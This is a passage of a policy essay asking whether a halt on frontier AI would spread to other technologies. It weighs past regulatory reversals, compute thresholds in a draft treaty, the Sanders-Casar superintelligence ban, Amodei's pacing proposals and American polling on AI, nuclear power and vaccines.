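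These cases count against the idea that any restriction on AI will automatically tighten, but they are weaker evidence about a halt. The AI Act doesn't forbid companies to develop stronger models, and the American order affected two products with paying customers, who noticed at once when the products disappeared. A halt would prevent new models from being built, so nobody would be used to having them.

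### What keeps restrictions in place

The supersonic ban probably persisted in large part because there were no existing users to oppose it. After Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, no large American company had one to sell, and passengers who had never crossed the country in three hours didn't campaign for it. AI differs in that over a billion people use current models, and many would expect better ones to be useful. But most would not know which particular medicine or service they lacked because of a halt.

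Industries also lose the skilled workers and suppliers they would need to resume work after restrictions are lifted. At the Vogtle nuclear plant, contractors had to train workers and find suppliers because Americans had hardly attempted such a project in decades. AI would probably lose less, because researchers can keep papers, software and old models at almost no cost, and ordinary demand for chips would keep chip factories open unless the halt also covered chipmaking.

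Companies that have adapted to a restriction may not want it to end. German utilities fought the nuclear phase-out at first, but by the time politicians began to regret it, the utilities had closed their plants and planned their businesses around other sources of power. Likewise, a firm that has paid for an expensive approval loses an advantage when its competitors no longer need one.

Procedural requirements also slow reversal. To tighten or loosen a rule, American agencies must usually publish a proposal, read the comments and defend their reasons in court. This helps explain why the FAA and the NRC both missed deadlines set by a president who strongly supported the changes. It also limits how far one president can commit the next, which matters to anyone considering building a reactor to last 60 years.

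### What ended them

Demand for energy has helped nuclear power more than arguments about excessive caution have. Critics had complained about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for decades, but for much of that time American electricity use barely grew and gas was cheap. Now data centres need more power, and Trump wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. Part of this demand comes from AI, so a halt could remove some of the pressure that is loosening the rules on reactors. That would harm nuclear power, but through the electricity market rather than through a habit of precaution.

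Political coalitions changed as well. Many Democrats who would once have opposed reactors now support them because of climate change. Finan reports that a House committee approved six nuclear bills unanimously in September 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Summary of the Nuclear Bills* (2026) lists four more in a separate law on building permits. In May 2025, Belgium repealed its 2003 law phasing out nuclear power, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imported gas look dangerous. By the end of that year, only two of its seven reactors were still running.

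Rivalry between states has also helped loosen precautionary regulation. American politicians often mention that China and Russia are building and exporting reactors, and Europeans were worried about competition from American and Chinese AI when they delayed their own AI rules.

Some people propose sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. An official who would be blamed for dropping a safety rule may never propose its repeal, but with a sunset clause she has to justify keeping it. The NRC has begun to use them. Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reports that the agency's requirement for designers of new reactors to study the impact of a large aircraft will expire on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it. The agency can extend it for up to five years, after asking the public about its costs and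 benefits. It first tried to add the expiry date through a fast procedure, but public objections delayed the change.

An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a restriction will end. Congress's ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos is part of an annual spending law, so it expires every year, but Congress has renewed it each time since 1996. The bar on trials involving heritable changes to embryos also expires and is renewed every year. When a House subcommittee left that bar out in 2019, the full committee put it back within weeks. A sunset clause forces legislators to decide whether to keep a restriction, but they will usually renew it if the technology's opponents are better organised than its supporters.

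### How long reversals took

| Restriction | Time until a government chose to loosen it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Under 3 weeks | Over |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | About 2 years | Postponed before they applied |
| Japan's reactor shutdown | About 4 years | 15 of 54 reactors have restarted |
| EU rules on gene-edited plants | 8 years | New law applies from 2028 |
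| Belgium's nuclear phase-out | 22 years | Repealed, but most reactors had closed |
| American nuclear rules after Three Mile Island | 45 years, until the ADVANCE Act | Partly rewritten |
| American ban on supersonic flight over land | 52 years | Still in force |

The delays range from weeks to half a century, so restrictions can end, but they don't reliably end when they stop making sense. The date for American nuclear power is debatable, since the NRC reformed its licensing in 1989, only ten years after Three Mile Island. The table leaves out restrictions that no government has seriously tried to lift, such as most bans on human cloning, so it makes reversal look easier than it is. It also leaves out the short moratorium on recombinant DNA.

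In the comments on Hanson's post, one person calls nuclear energy the classic example of a change that opponents blocked indefinitely. Another replies that the United States has 94 operating reactors and China has 63. The first answers that the potential was vastly larger. Both have a point, because Americans never stopped using nuclear power but built very little of it for about 40 years. A reform in 2024 came too late to provide the plants they might have had in 1990.

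A restriction that lasts for decades and then ends weakens the claim that a halt would be permanent, but it supports the more modest claim that a halt could last long enough for people to get used to it. Someone who was 30 when the supersonic ban began is now over 80. The later premises need separate evidence, because a long restriction on one technology doesn't show that it led officials to restrict others.

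The recent reversals seem to have a common cause, an administration that favours deregulation. Trump ordered changes to the rules on reactors and supersonic aircraft within about two weeks of each other, although the two industries have little in common. If a change of government can loosen several restrictions together, a different government could have tightened several together without one restriction leading to the next. But the administration did not favour looser rules for every technology. In the same month as the nuclear order, Trump sharply restricted gain-of-function research on dangerous germs.

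Examples from abroad also contributed to most of these reversals. Japan could see other countries running reactors safely, and European farmers could see competitors gaining access to gene-edited crops. Another commenter on Hanson's blog points out that a worldwide pause on AI would leave no country outside it to show what the others were missing. If every country complied, it would also remove the fear of falling behind a rival. Pressure from other countries would probably end a national halt within years. That pressure was one of the main reasons the other restrictions ended, so a global halt that held without it could easily last longer than any restriction in the table.

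## Could the law confine a halt to frontier AI?

In 2018, EU judges restricted gene editing by applying a statute that legislators had worded broadly in 2001. The ruling required no new fear of gene editing, and a halt on AI could likewise reach other technologies without anyone becoming more cautious. Much would depend on how the halt's drafters defined what they wanted to stop, and on how well that definition worked ten or twenty years later.

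### Ways to draw the line

Computation is the easiest thing for a law to measure. An inspector who knows which chips a company used to train a model, and for how long, can estimate the number of arithmetic operations without knowing what the model does. But a compute threshold doesn't distinguish a chatbot from a weather model trained with the same amount of computation. It also misses improvements that need little extra training, such as letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers.

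A capability test measures what a model can do, so a law based on one could in principle exempt large harmless models and cover small dangerous ones. But a developer has to build a model before anyone can test it, and testers may overlook an ability. A legislature that wants to ban human-level AI must also decide which humans a model has to match, and at how many tasks.

A law could avoid having to define intelligence by banning systems with particular traits, such as the ability to break into computers or resist attempts to switch them off. But useful products often have such traits. For example, a program that helps a bank find security holes in its systems can also help a thief find them.

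The newest idea is to limit the use of AI to build better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data or to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involved. A law against the whole spectrum would cover a lot of ordinary programming, but a law against only the far end might take effect too late.

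### How a compute threshold shrinks

The most detailed draft of a halt is the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is below the 4 × 10^24 operations they estimate were used to train DeepSeek-R1, a model released in early 2025. People could keep using existing models.

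If algorithms kept improving, developers would need less computation to reach the same ability, so a fixed limit on computation would allow stronger and stronger models. To hold ability constant, governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Under the older computer-vision estimate that Barnett cited, they would have to cut it about 10,000-fold over ten years. Scher and colleagues use a newer estimate for language models, in which the computation needed for a given ability falls faster, to a third each year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall by a factor of about 59,000 (3^10) over ten years, from 10^24 operations to 1.7 × 10^19.

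An H100, the Nvidia chip that people often use as a unit of AI computing power, can do roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. One H100 would take 63 years to reach the original limit, but only about nine hours to reach the new one. A good gaming computer, at perhaps a tenth of the speed, would reach the new limit in about four days. Under that limit, it would be a crime to repeat the 2018 training run of OpenAI's first GPT model, which took eight graphics processors a month and used roughly 8 × 10^19 operations.

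The limit would reach other fields well before the ten years were over. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, took about 3 × 10^21 operations to train. That is below even the draft's monitoring threshold, but after a little more than five years of cuts to the limit, a training run of that size would be banned.

These figures are very uncertain. The newer rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Over ten years, a halving time of fourteen months would require lowering the limit about 400-fold, and one of five months about 17 million-fold. The study's data end in 2023, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because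 AI is helping to build AI. But researchers developed many of these improvements on ever larger models, and the improvements may not work as well when everyone has to train small ones.

A limit on hardware has the same problem. The draft treaty bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues point out that the cluster inspectors must watch would also shrink by two-thirds every year. After two and a half years it would be a single chip, and after ten it would have less computing power than an ordinary phone. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

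Even without better algorithms, the 16-chip limit would apply to more people as chips got cheaper. If the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, the equivalent of 16 H100s would cost about $31,000 after a decade, which many small laboratories could afford.

### Restricting research instead

Governments could avoid most of these cuts by stopping the algorithms from improving, but they would have to restrict research to do it. In the table's baseline, the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. "Half as fast" means that this fall takes two years.

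| Algorithmic progress during the halt | Limit after ten years, in operations | Time for one H100 to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as before | 1.7 × 10^19 | 9 hours |
| Half as fast | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 months |
| A quarter as fast | 6.4 × 10^22 | 4 years |
| None | 10^24 | 63 years |

Halving the pace of research would be just enough to keep a program like AlphaFold 2 legal. A halt would probably slow research somewhat even without a ban on it, because the companies that pay for most of it could no longer sell the results. But a single discovery can make up for years of slower research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' normal progress.

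The transformer also shows how hard it is to write a narrow research ban. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, so a law against research aimed at superintelligence would have missed it. To catch it, the law would have had to cover machine translation, and probably speech recognition and much of statistics too, since nobody knew in advance which project would matter.

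Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and hope for "negligible collateral damage" outside AI. They expect the restrictions to affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, whom governments would check on through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. That may be how many people can improve frontier models today. But their treaty also has inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, so a biologist training a genome model of that size could use an existing algorithm but not invent a better one.

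The treaty would also let its members extend the research ban to other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. This is a sensible precaution if the aim is to stop superintelligence by any route, since a ban on one method would push researchers towards others. But it also means that officials could widen the ban based on what they think an unfamiliar line of research might one day produce.

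### The Sanders and Casar bill

The treaty mostly relies on quantities, whereas the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 relies on what systems can do. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It also covers AI able to disempower humanity, including by "undermining the U.S. government". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported the test as whether a system exceeds human ability, which would make the law much narrower. A system that does accounts, translation and legal research as well as a competent employee matches human performance in several domains but is far from a superintelligence.

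The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's definition of the term as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is skill at getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors said when they announced the bill that current models can do both. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems leading companies have already built.

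Reason seems to be right about the bill's wording. The word "possess" is especially broad, because thousands of universities, hospitals and companies run models they have downloaded, and some of those models can write the code for an AI experiment. A court that read the bill literally would also have trouble with neural architecture search, a technique that automatically designs small networks to recognise images on phones, because it automates part of AI research even though nobody expects it to lead to an AI takeover.

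But a law that bans existing AI as well as stronger AI does not yet spread regulation to other technologies. Its fault is that it restrains more AI than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The words "could lead to" are a bigger risk to other fields. If courts treated the six traits as examples rather than a complete list, an agency could argue that a new kind of chip or a discovery about memory in the brain had given some system a seventh trait.

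Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". In practice, the law would then deter some work it doesn't prohibit. A robotics company unsure whether its software had one of the traits would have good reason to stop work, even if a court would eventually have cleared it.

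The bill would also create a cabinet department to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The department would write rules for advanced AI, and companies would need its approval before deploying a system. Development of advanced AI would stop until the rules existed. This is the strong form of the precautionary principle. Because the department's mission would cover the dangers of AI in general, it could pay attention to AI in cars, hospitals and farms as well as at the frontier. Its authority would be narrower than the Environmental Protection Agency's over chemicals but broader than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's over nuclear energy.

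Some people who favour regulation also think the bill is too broad. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. The bill's pause would end once the department had rules and a review process. The ban on superintelligence has no such end condition, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift it.

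### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. In September he wrote that "pacing" the frontier does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, limits that companies in democracies would agree on with government support, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. Part 2, published on 30 November, turned these proposals into principles for legislation, including risk assessments, compulsory testing and a speed limit on self-improvement.

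The speed limit is the narrowest restriction in any of these proposals. After developing a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. During the wait, the company could still train other models or use the new one to look for medicines. The rule would cover a few companies and one activity, and there is no obvious way it could be applied to a protein laboratory or a carmaker. However, an agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and a long enough wait would start to resemble a halt on AI-assisted research.

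The 60-to-90-day wait would also achieve little by the standards of people who want a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The model projects that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay these by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds that offer almost indescribably inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so the 14-day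 waits would add up to 84 days.

Amodei would also let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure. His proposal leaves more of the burden of proof with the government than the Sanders and Casar bill does, so it would be a weaker precedent for making other inventors prove their products safe. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes over how officials use it, because nobody yet knows how to assess the risks reliably. He would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research and development. A cap requires no judgement about how dangerous a model is, but officials would still have to decide which experiments count towards it, and a company that develops both chatbots and medicines could easily disagree with them.

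Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has a more ambitious plan. Its detailed scenario *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would do this by slowing research. It bans runaway self-improvement but is far from a freeze on technology, since in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group adds that domestic rules could come first and expand into international ones. The rules would control when companies in a given country may develop AI above a specified capability level.

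| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would allow | What officials would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations; research towards superintelligence | Existing models; narrow uses such as self-driving cars | New thresholds; which research to ban; when to end the halt |
| *AI 2040* | Runaway self-improvement; superintelligence before 2040 | Slower AI development | How fast to go |
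| Sanders and Casar bill | Superintelligence, permanently; systems with a listed trait; advanced development until there are rules | Less advanced AI without those traits | Rules for advanced AI; approval of each system |
| Amodei's principles | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones for 60–90 days | Further training and other uses | Length of the wait; whether to block a risky model |

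The measures least likely to spread to other technologies would also delay AI the least. A waiting period can be very narrow because it leaves companies free to train the next model. A halt meant to last for decades has to account for cheaper chips, better algorithms and new methods, and each of these gives drafters a reason to widen the halt.

The conditions for ending a halt can widen too. Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed halt once researchers had been solving problems in controlling AI for years and experts agreed that the methods worked. They add that world leaders may want to require progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and misuse. These problems are serious, but they aren't unique to AI. If a government kept AI illegal because it would put people out of work, it would have a precedent for banning driverless lorries or warehouse robots for the same reason.

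### Chips, biology, robots and brains

A long halt would almost certainly regulate chips directly, because tracking them is the main way to enforce it. Under the draft treaty, governments would locate existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory, restrict exports of chips and the equipment for making them, and inspect how people use them. A university with 20 H100s would have to put them in a monitored site even if it used them only to simulate the climate. Chipmakers could still design faster chips, but officials would have to know where each one went.

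An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is blunter. Introduced in March, it would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. It would restrict data centres because of what some of their customers might do. It has no expiry date and no safety test that a builder could meet, so the halt would last until Congress passed another law.

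Among specialised AI models, those for biology are the most likely to be caught by a compute threshold. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each letter, so Evo 2 required about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the draft treaty's limit. Evo 2 can help predict which mutations cause disease, but it cannot plan, converse or write software. Its successors would need one of the treaty's exemptions for safe, specialised AI.

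An AI law can cover biology on purpose, because of a separate danger, and not only through careless wording. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the limit was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Officials worried that such models could help someone design a pathogen. The order required only reports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

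Some robots would be easier to exempt from a halt than others. Scher and colleagues name self-driving cars as the exemption, and a machine that welds car doors is nowhere near any of the limits. A household robot is more difficult because it has to understand speech, plan and handle unfamiliar objects, and developers increasingly build such robots on general-purpose models. The Sanders and Casar bill forbids AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks, and a household robot would come closer to doing that as it became more useful.

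A brain emulation is a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular brain's thinking. A successful emulation of a person would match human performance by definition, and a court would have to decide whether it was an "artificial intelligence system". This is a distant prospect. The complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain that scientists published in 2024 has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. The draft treaty could cover emulation by extending its research ban to it as a new route to superintelligence. Many supporters of a halt would want that, since a simulated mind might run thousands of times faster than a human one. But it would be undesirable for the ban to spread to the brain mapping that comes first, which could also help people with epilepsy or dementia.

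### Keeping the scope narrow

Precise definitions are the obvious way to confine a halt to frontier AI, but they go out of date. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warned that the definitions in American AI bills may not fit future models. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more generally that laws written for a particular new technology turn out brittle, protect established companies and discourage experiments. For someone worried about regulation spreading to other technologies, though, brittleness is partly an advantage, because a law that names a particular kind of model will fail by missing new inventions rather than by covering too many, as a ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence would.

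The Montreal Protocol suggests a compromise. A halt could list the kinds of system it forbids and require a vote, with published evidence, to add another. Any widening would then be a decision that people could see and oppose, unlike the extension of Europe's crop rules to gene editing. But governments took years to add new chemicals to the protocol. If an AI company found a way around the list, a supporter of the halt would reasonably worry that a vote would come too late and want to give an agency emergency powers. Those powers would need to lapse quickly unless the legislature confirmed each use.

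Expiry dates apply the same idea to the whole law. Another essay in Lawfare recommends limiting how long technology laws last and guarding against "inadvertent creep". But legislators can renew such a law, as Congress does every year with its embryo rules. According to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest, they can also use the promise of a later review to win over opponents of a bill. Barnett expects a sudden jump in capability when a halt ends, which would be another argument for renewing the halt.

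An exemption defined by purpose is more useful than one that covers only familiar methods, as Europe's exemption for mutagenesis did. An exemption for medical models, for example, would cover methods that nobody has invented yet. But people would abuse it. A developer could train a general-purpose model on medical journals along with everything else and call it a doctor's assistant. Inspectors would have to test whether exempt models were specialised, which would raise the same difficulties as a capability test, though only for the few models above the threshold.

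A law could also require the regulator to estimate and publish the benefits lost to each restriction. This would partly correct the incentives behind a regulatory ratchet, because an official who blocked a biological model would have to quantify the treatments people might lose. The figure would be a guess, since nobody can observe an invention that never happened. An agency might also avoid making the estimate, as the NRC often did with radiation doses.

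The risk of extinction would weaken this duty further. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. At the $9 million per death that the NRC uses, avoiding that chance is worth $72 billion. A regulator could therefore justify forbidding almost any single product by claiming that it slightly raises the odds of extinction, and nobody could measure such an effect to disprove the claim. To have any force, the duty would also need a rule about evidence, such as requiring the agency to show a specific way the model could cause a catastrophe.

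## Do fears about AI carry over to other technologies today?

Even a carefully drafted halt on AI could lead to restrictions on other technologies if the fears behind it made people want to restrict those too. The years since 2022 offer a rough test. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months Americans were much more worried about AI. If fear spreads easily between technologies, support for technologies such as nuclear power and vaccines should have fallen soon afterwards. This test can't show what a long halt would do, since no country has had one.

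### AI and other technologies in the polls

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share who were more concerned than excited rose within eight months, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% around the start of August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

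Other polls also show that Americans are negative about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys with random samples, all of which found more people with a negative view of AI than a positive one. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that month, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The trend since 2023 is less clear. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a survey in which attitudes improved for two years before worsening in 2026.

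People who want AI to slow down don't necessarily dislike new technology. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults said promoting technological innovation should be a very or extremely important goal of the government's AI policy (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

The table compares Pew's AI question with questions about nuclear power, self-driving cars and vaccines. The nuclear figures come from Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* and Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*. The self-driving car figures come from surveys of drivers by AAA, a motoring association, reported in Auto Dealer Today's *Consumers Still Wary of Driverless Tech* (2024) and KQAK's *AAA*. Pew asked about vaccines in 2019 and 2023, and KFF, a health research organisation,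 asked the same thing in between.

| Share of Americans who | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited about AI | 38% (2022) | 52% (2023), 52% (2026) |
| Favour more nuclear plants | 43% (2020) | 59% (2025) |
| Want more emphasis on nuclear power | 39% (2021) | 46% (2026) |
| Are afraid of fully self-driving cars (drivers only) | 55% (2022) | 68% (2023), 66% (2024), 61% (2025) |
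| Would require measles vaccination for public school | 82% (2019) | 71% (late 2022), 70% (2023) |

Support for nuclear power rose while Americans were becoming afraid of AI, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of AI spread easily to other technologies. It rose among both Democrats and Republicans, and the 46% Gallup found is the highest since it began asking that question in 2013. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a survey by an environmental group, found support for research on new kinds of reactor at its highest in nine years.

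In March 2026, Gallup also asked people about building an AI data centre in their area, using the same wording as its question about nuclear plants. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed the data centre and 53% the nuclear plant. Half of the data centres' opponents mentioned their use of resources such as water and energy, and relatively few mentioned AI itself, so the whole gap should not be attributed to fear of AI. But people who had become afraid of technology in general would be unlikely to have become more willing to live near a nuclear plant.

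Nuclear power is an imperfect test, because people who worry that data centres will cause electricity shortages or high bills may favour reactors for that reason. Fear of AI could have slightly reduced support for nuclear power while demand for energy raised it by more.

Fear of self-driving cars rose before concern about AI did, so it doesn't seem to have spread from AI. It jumped by 13 points between AAA's 2022 and 2023 surveys, but AAA did the second survey in January 2023, a few weeks after Pew found concern about AI still at its old level. Fear of the cars then declined a little while concern about AI stayed high, and Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, suggests that the public may still be warming to them.

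Drivers also distinguish between kinds of automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on surveys of about 2,000 people a year. Over that period, drivers became less comfortable with fully automated cars, taxis and buses, but more comfortable with fully automated trains. They also came to trust systems that steer and control speed while a driver watches the road. The foundation thinks news about robotaxis passing stopped school buses and making illegal turns may have made people doubt the safety of driverless cars.

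The fall in support for compulsory vaccination also came too early to be a reaction to ChatGPT. Support had already fallen by 11 points when KFF did its poll between 29 November and 8 December 2022, when ChatGPT was about a week old. Covid-19 is the obvious explanation. Many people who oppose compulsory vaccination are also happy for others to have the vaccine, so their opposition isn't quite a wish to restrain a technology. Gene editing lacks a comparable yearly series, and a single survey from before ChatGPT can't show a trend. When Pew asked in November 2021 about widespread gene editing to reduce babies' risk of disease, 30% thought it would be good for society, 30% thought it would be bad and 39% weren't sure.

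Even if all these series had moved together, they could have had a common cause, such as a loss of trust in scientists during the pandemic. A better test would follow the same people over time and check whether those who became afraid of AI were more likely to turn against other technologies later.

The polls show that different groups worry about different technologies. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Republicans account for almost all of the fall in support for compulsory vaccination, yet they are keener on nuclear power than Democrats are. Republicans also turned sharply against wind power over the same years, and only 22% now want more emphasis on it. Party loyalty can evidently change people's views of a technology without any fear spreading from another one.

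Gender is an exception to this pattern. In Gallup's polls, 67% of women and 38% of men opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and 55% of women and 43% of men strongly opposed a data centre. Women were less favourable to nuclear power long before people worried about chatbots, so the two gaps seem to have a common cause, which could be a general difference in caution.

### Dispositions, analogies and experiments

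Psychologists have found that some people are wary of many technologies at once. In *The Aversion to Tampering with Nature (ATN) Scale*, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2020) developed a short questionnaire to measure discomfort with altering the natural world. People with high scores tended to oppose geoengineering, genetically modified organisms, pesticides, cloning, gene therapy and nanoparticles. Opinions about these six therefore go together because of an attitude people already hold. Nothing in the study suggests that banning one of them would make people more averse to tampering with nature.

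Many scientists feared that nanotechnology, which makes materials and devices at the scale of molecules, would meet the same hostility as genetically modified crops. It became prominent in the early 2000s, when the dispute over those crops was at its height in Europe. The hostility mostly didn't spread to nanotechnology. Terre Satterfield and colleagues (2009) combined 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan in *Anticipating the perceived risk of nanotechnologies*. People who thought the benefits would exceed the risks outnumbered those who thought the opposite by three to one, although 44% were unsure.

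Opinions that unsettled could still have changed. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this with more than 1,800 Americans in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). Some participants read only a brief definition of nanotechnology, while others also read a balanced account of its possible risks and benefits. People with different values had much the same opinion when they read only the definition. Among those who read the longer account, the researchers estimated that 86% of people who favoured hierarchy and individualism thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 23% of those who favoured equality and community.

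The second group also tends to be more worried about nuclear power and pollution. As soon as its members knew enough about nanotechnology, they seem to have fitted it into their existing outlook, while the first group became more enthusiastic. This is evidence that attitudes to one technology can predict attitudes to another. But the experiment didn't vary what people had heard about modified crops, so it provides no evidence that the quarrel over them changed anyone's view of nanotechnology.

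Synthetic biology, which designs organisms with new functions, is much closer to genetic modification. When Nicole Kronberger and colleagues held focus groups on it in Austria, participants readily compared it with modified crops, which most Austrians dislike. Such comparisons could well make people more hostile to synthetic biology. But a few group discussions can't show how much more hostile, or whether the participants would have been just as suspicious without modified crops.

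The best experiments on transfer are about AI itself. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung report 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. Participants read that either an algorithm or a human official had made a mistake in a public service, such as miscalculating a disability benefit. They then judged how likely a different algorithm or official was to make a mistake. They generalised more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another, because they thought algorithms were much alike.

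A failure by one AI system can therefore damage confidence in an unrelated one. This matches the earlier cases, in which restraint on modified crops spread to gene-edited crops but not to unrelated fields. A frightening incident with a frontier model would probably harm medical software more than gene therapy. But Longoni and colleagues measured what people expected after a failure, not whether a ban on one system makes people want to ban others.

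### Who wants to stop AI?

Voters who distinguish between technologies might still elect politicians who don't. Senator Bernie Sanders is the clearest example of a politician who would restrain several technologies. He cast one of the two Senate votes against the ADVANCE Act, the 2024 nuclear reform. His 2020 presidential campaign plan would have stopped new nuclear plants and the renewal of existing plants' licences. In 2016 he also voted against the 21st Century Cures Act, which eased some rules for approving medicines, though he objected mainly because he saw it as a gift to drug companies.

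Greg Casar, who joined Sanders in announcing the bill to ban superintelligence, has supported new construction. As a city councillor in Austin, he wrote a 2019 programme that lets developers build more densely if they include affordable homes. In 2024 he introduced a bill to connect the Texas electricity grid to the rest of the country, which would require new power lines. He and Sanders agree about AI but don't share a general preference for stopping things. Sanders opposed nuclear power decades before he took up AI, so fear of AI can't have caused that opposition.

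The same is true of many groups that oppose data centres. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental organisations asked Congress for a national moratorium on building them. Food & Water Watch, which organised the letter, had wanted to ban hydraulic fracturing since 2011. Another signatory, Friends of the Earth, began in 1969 partly because its founder, David Brower, had fallen out with the Sierra Club over a nuclear plant in California. These groups opposed other technologies before they opposed data centres, but a moratorium on data centres might still help their other campaigns, including those against nuclear power.

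Conservatives who distrust AI tend to oppose a different set of technologies. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has pressed for state limits on AI and data centres, and he signed the state's bans on lab-grown meat in 2024 and geoengineering in 2025. The Catholic Church published a document warning about AI in January 2025, but it had already condemned in vitro fertilisation in 1987. Its concern with human dignity explains both positions better than the idea that one led to the other. The Church has no comparable objection to nuclear reactors or genetically modified crops.

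Someone can want faster AI development and still restrict other technologies. President Trump responded to calls for an AI slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). On his first day back in office in 2025, he had stopped new leases for offshore wind farms.

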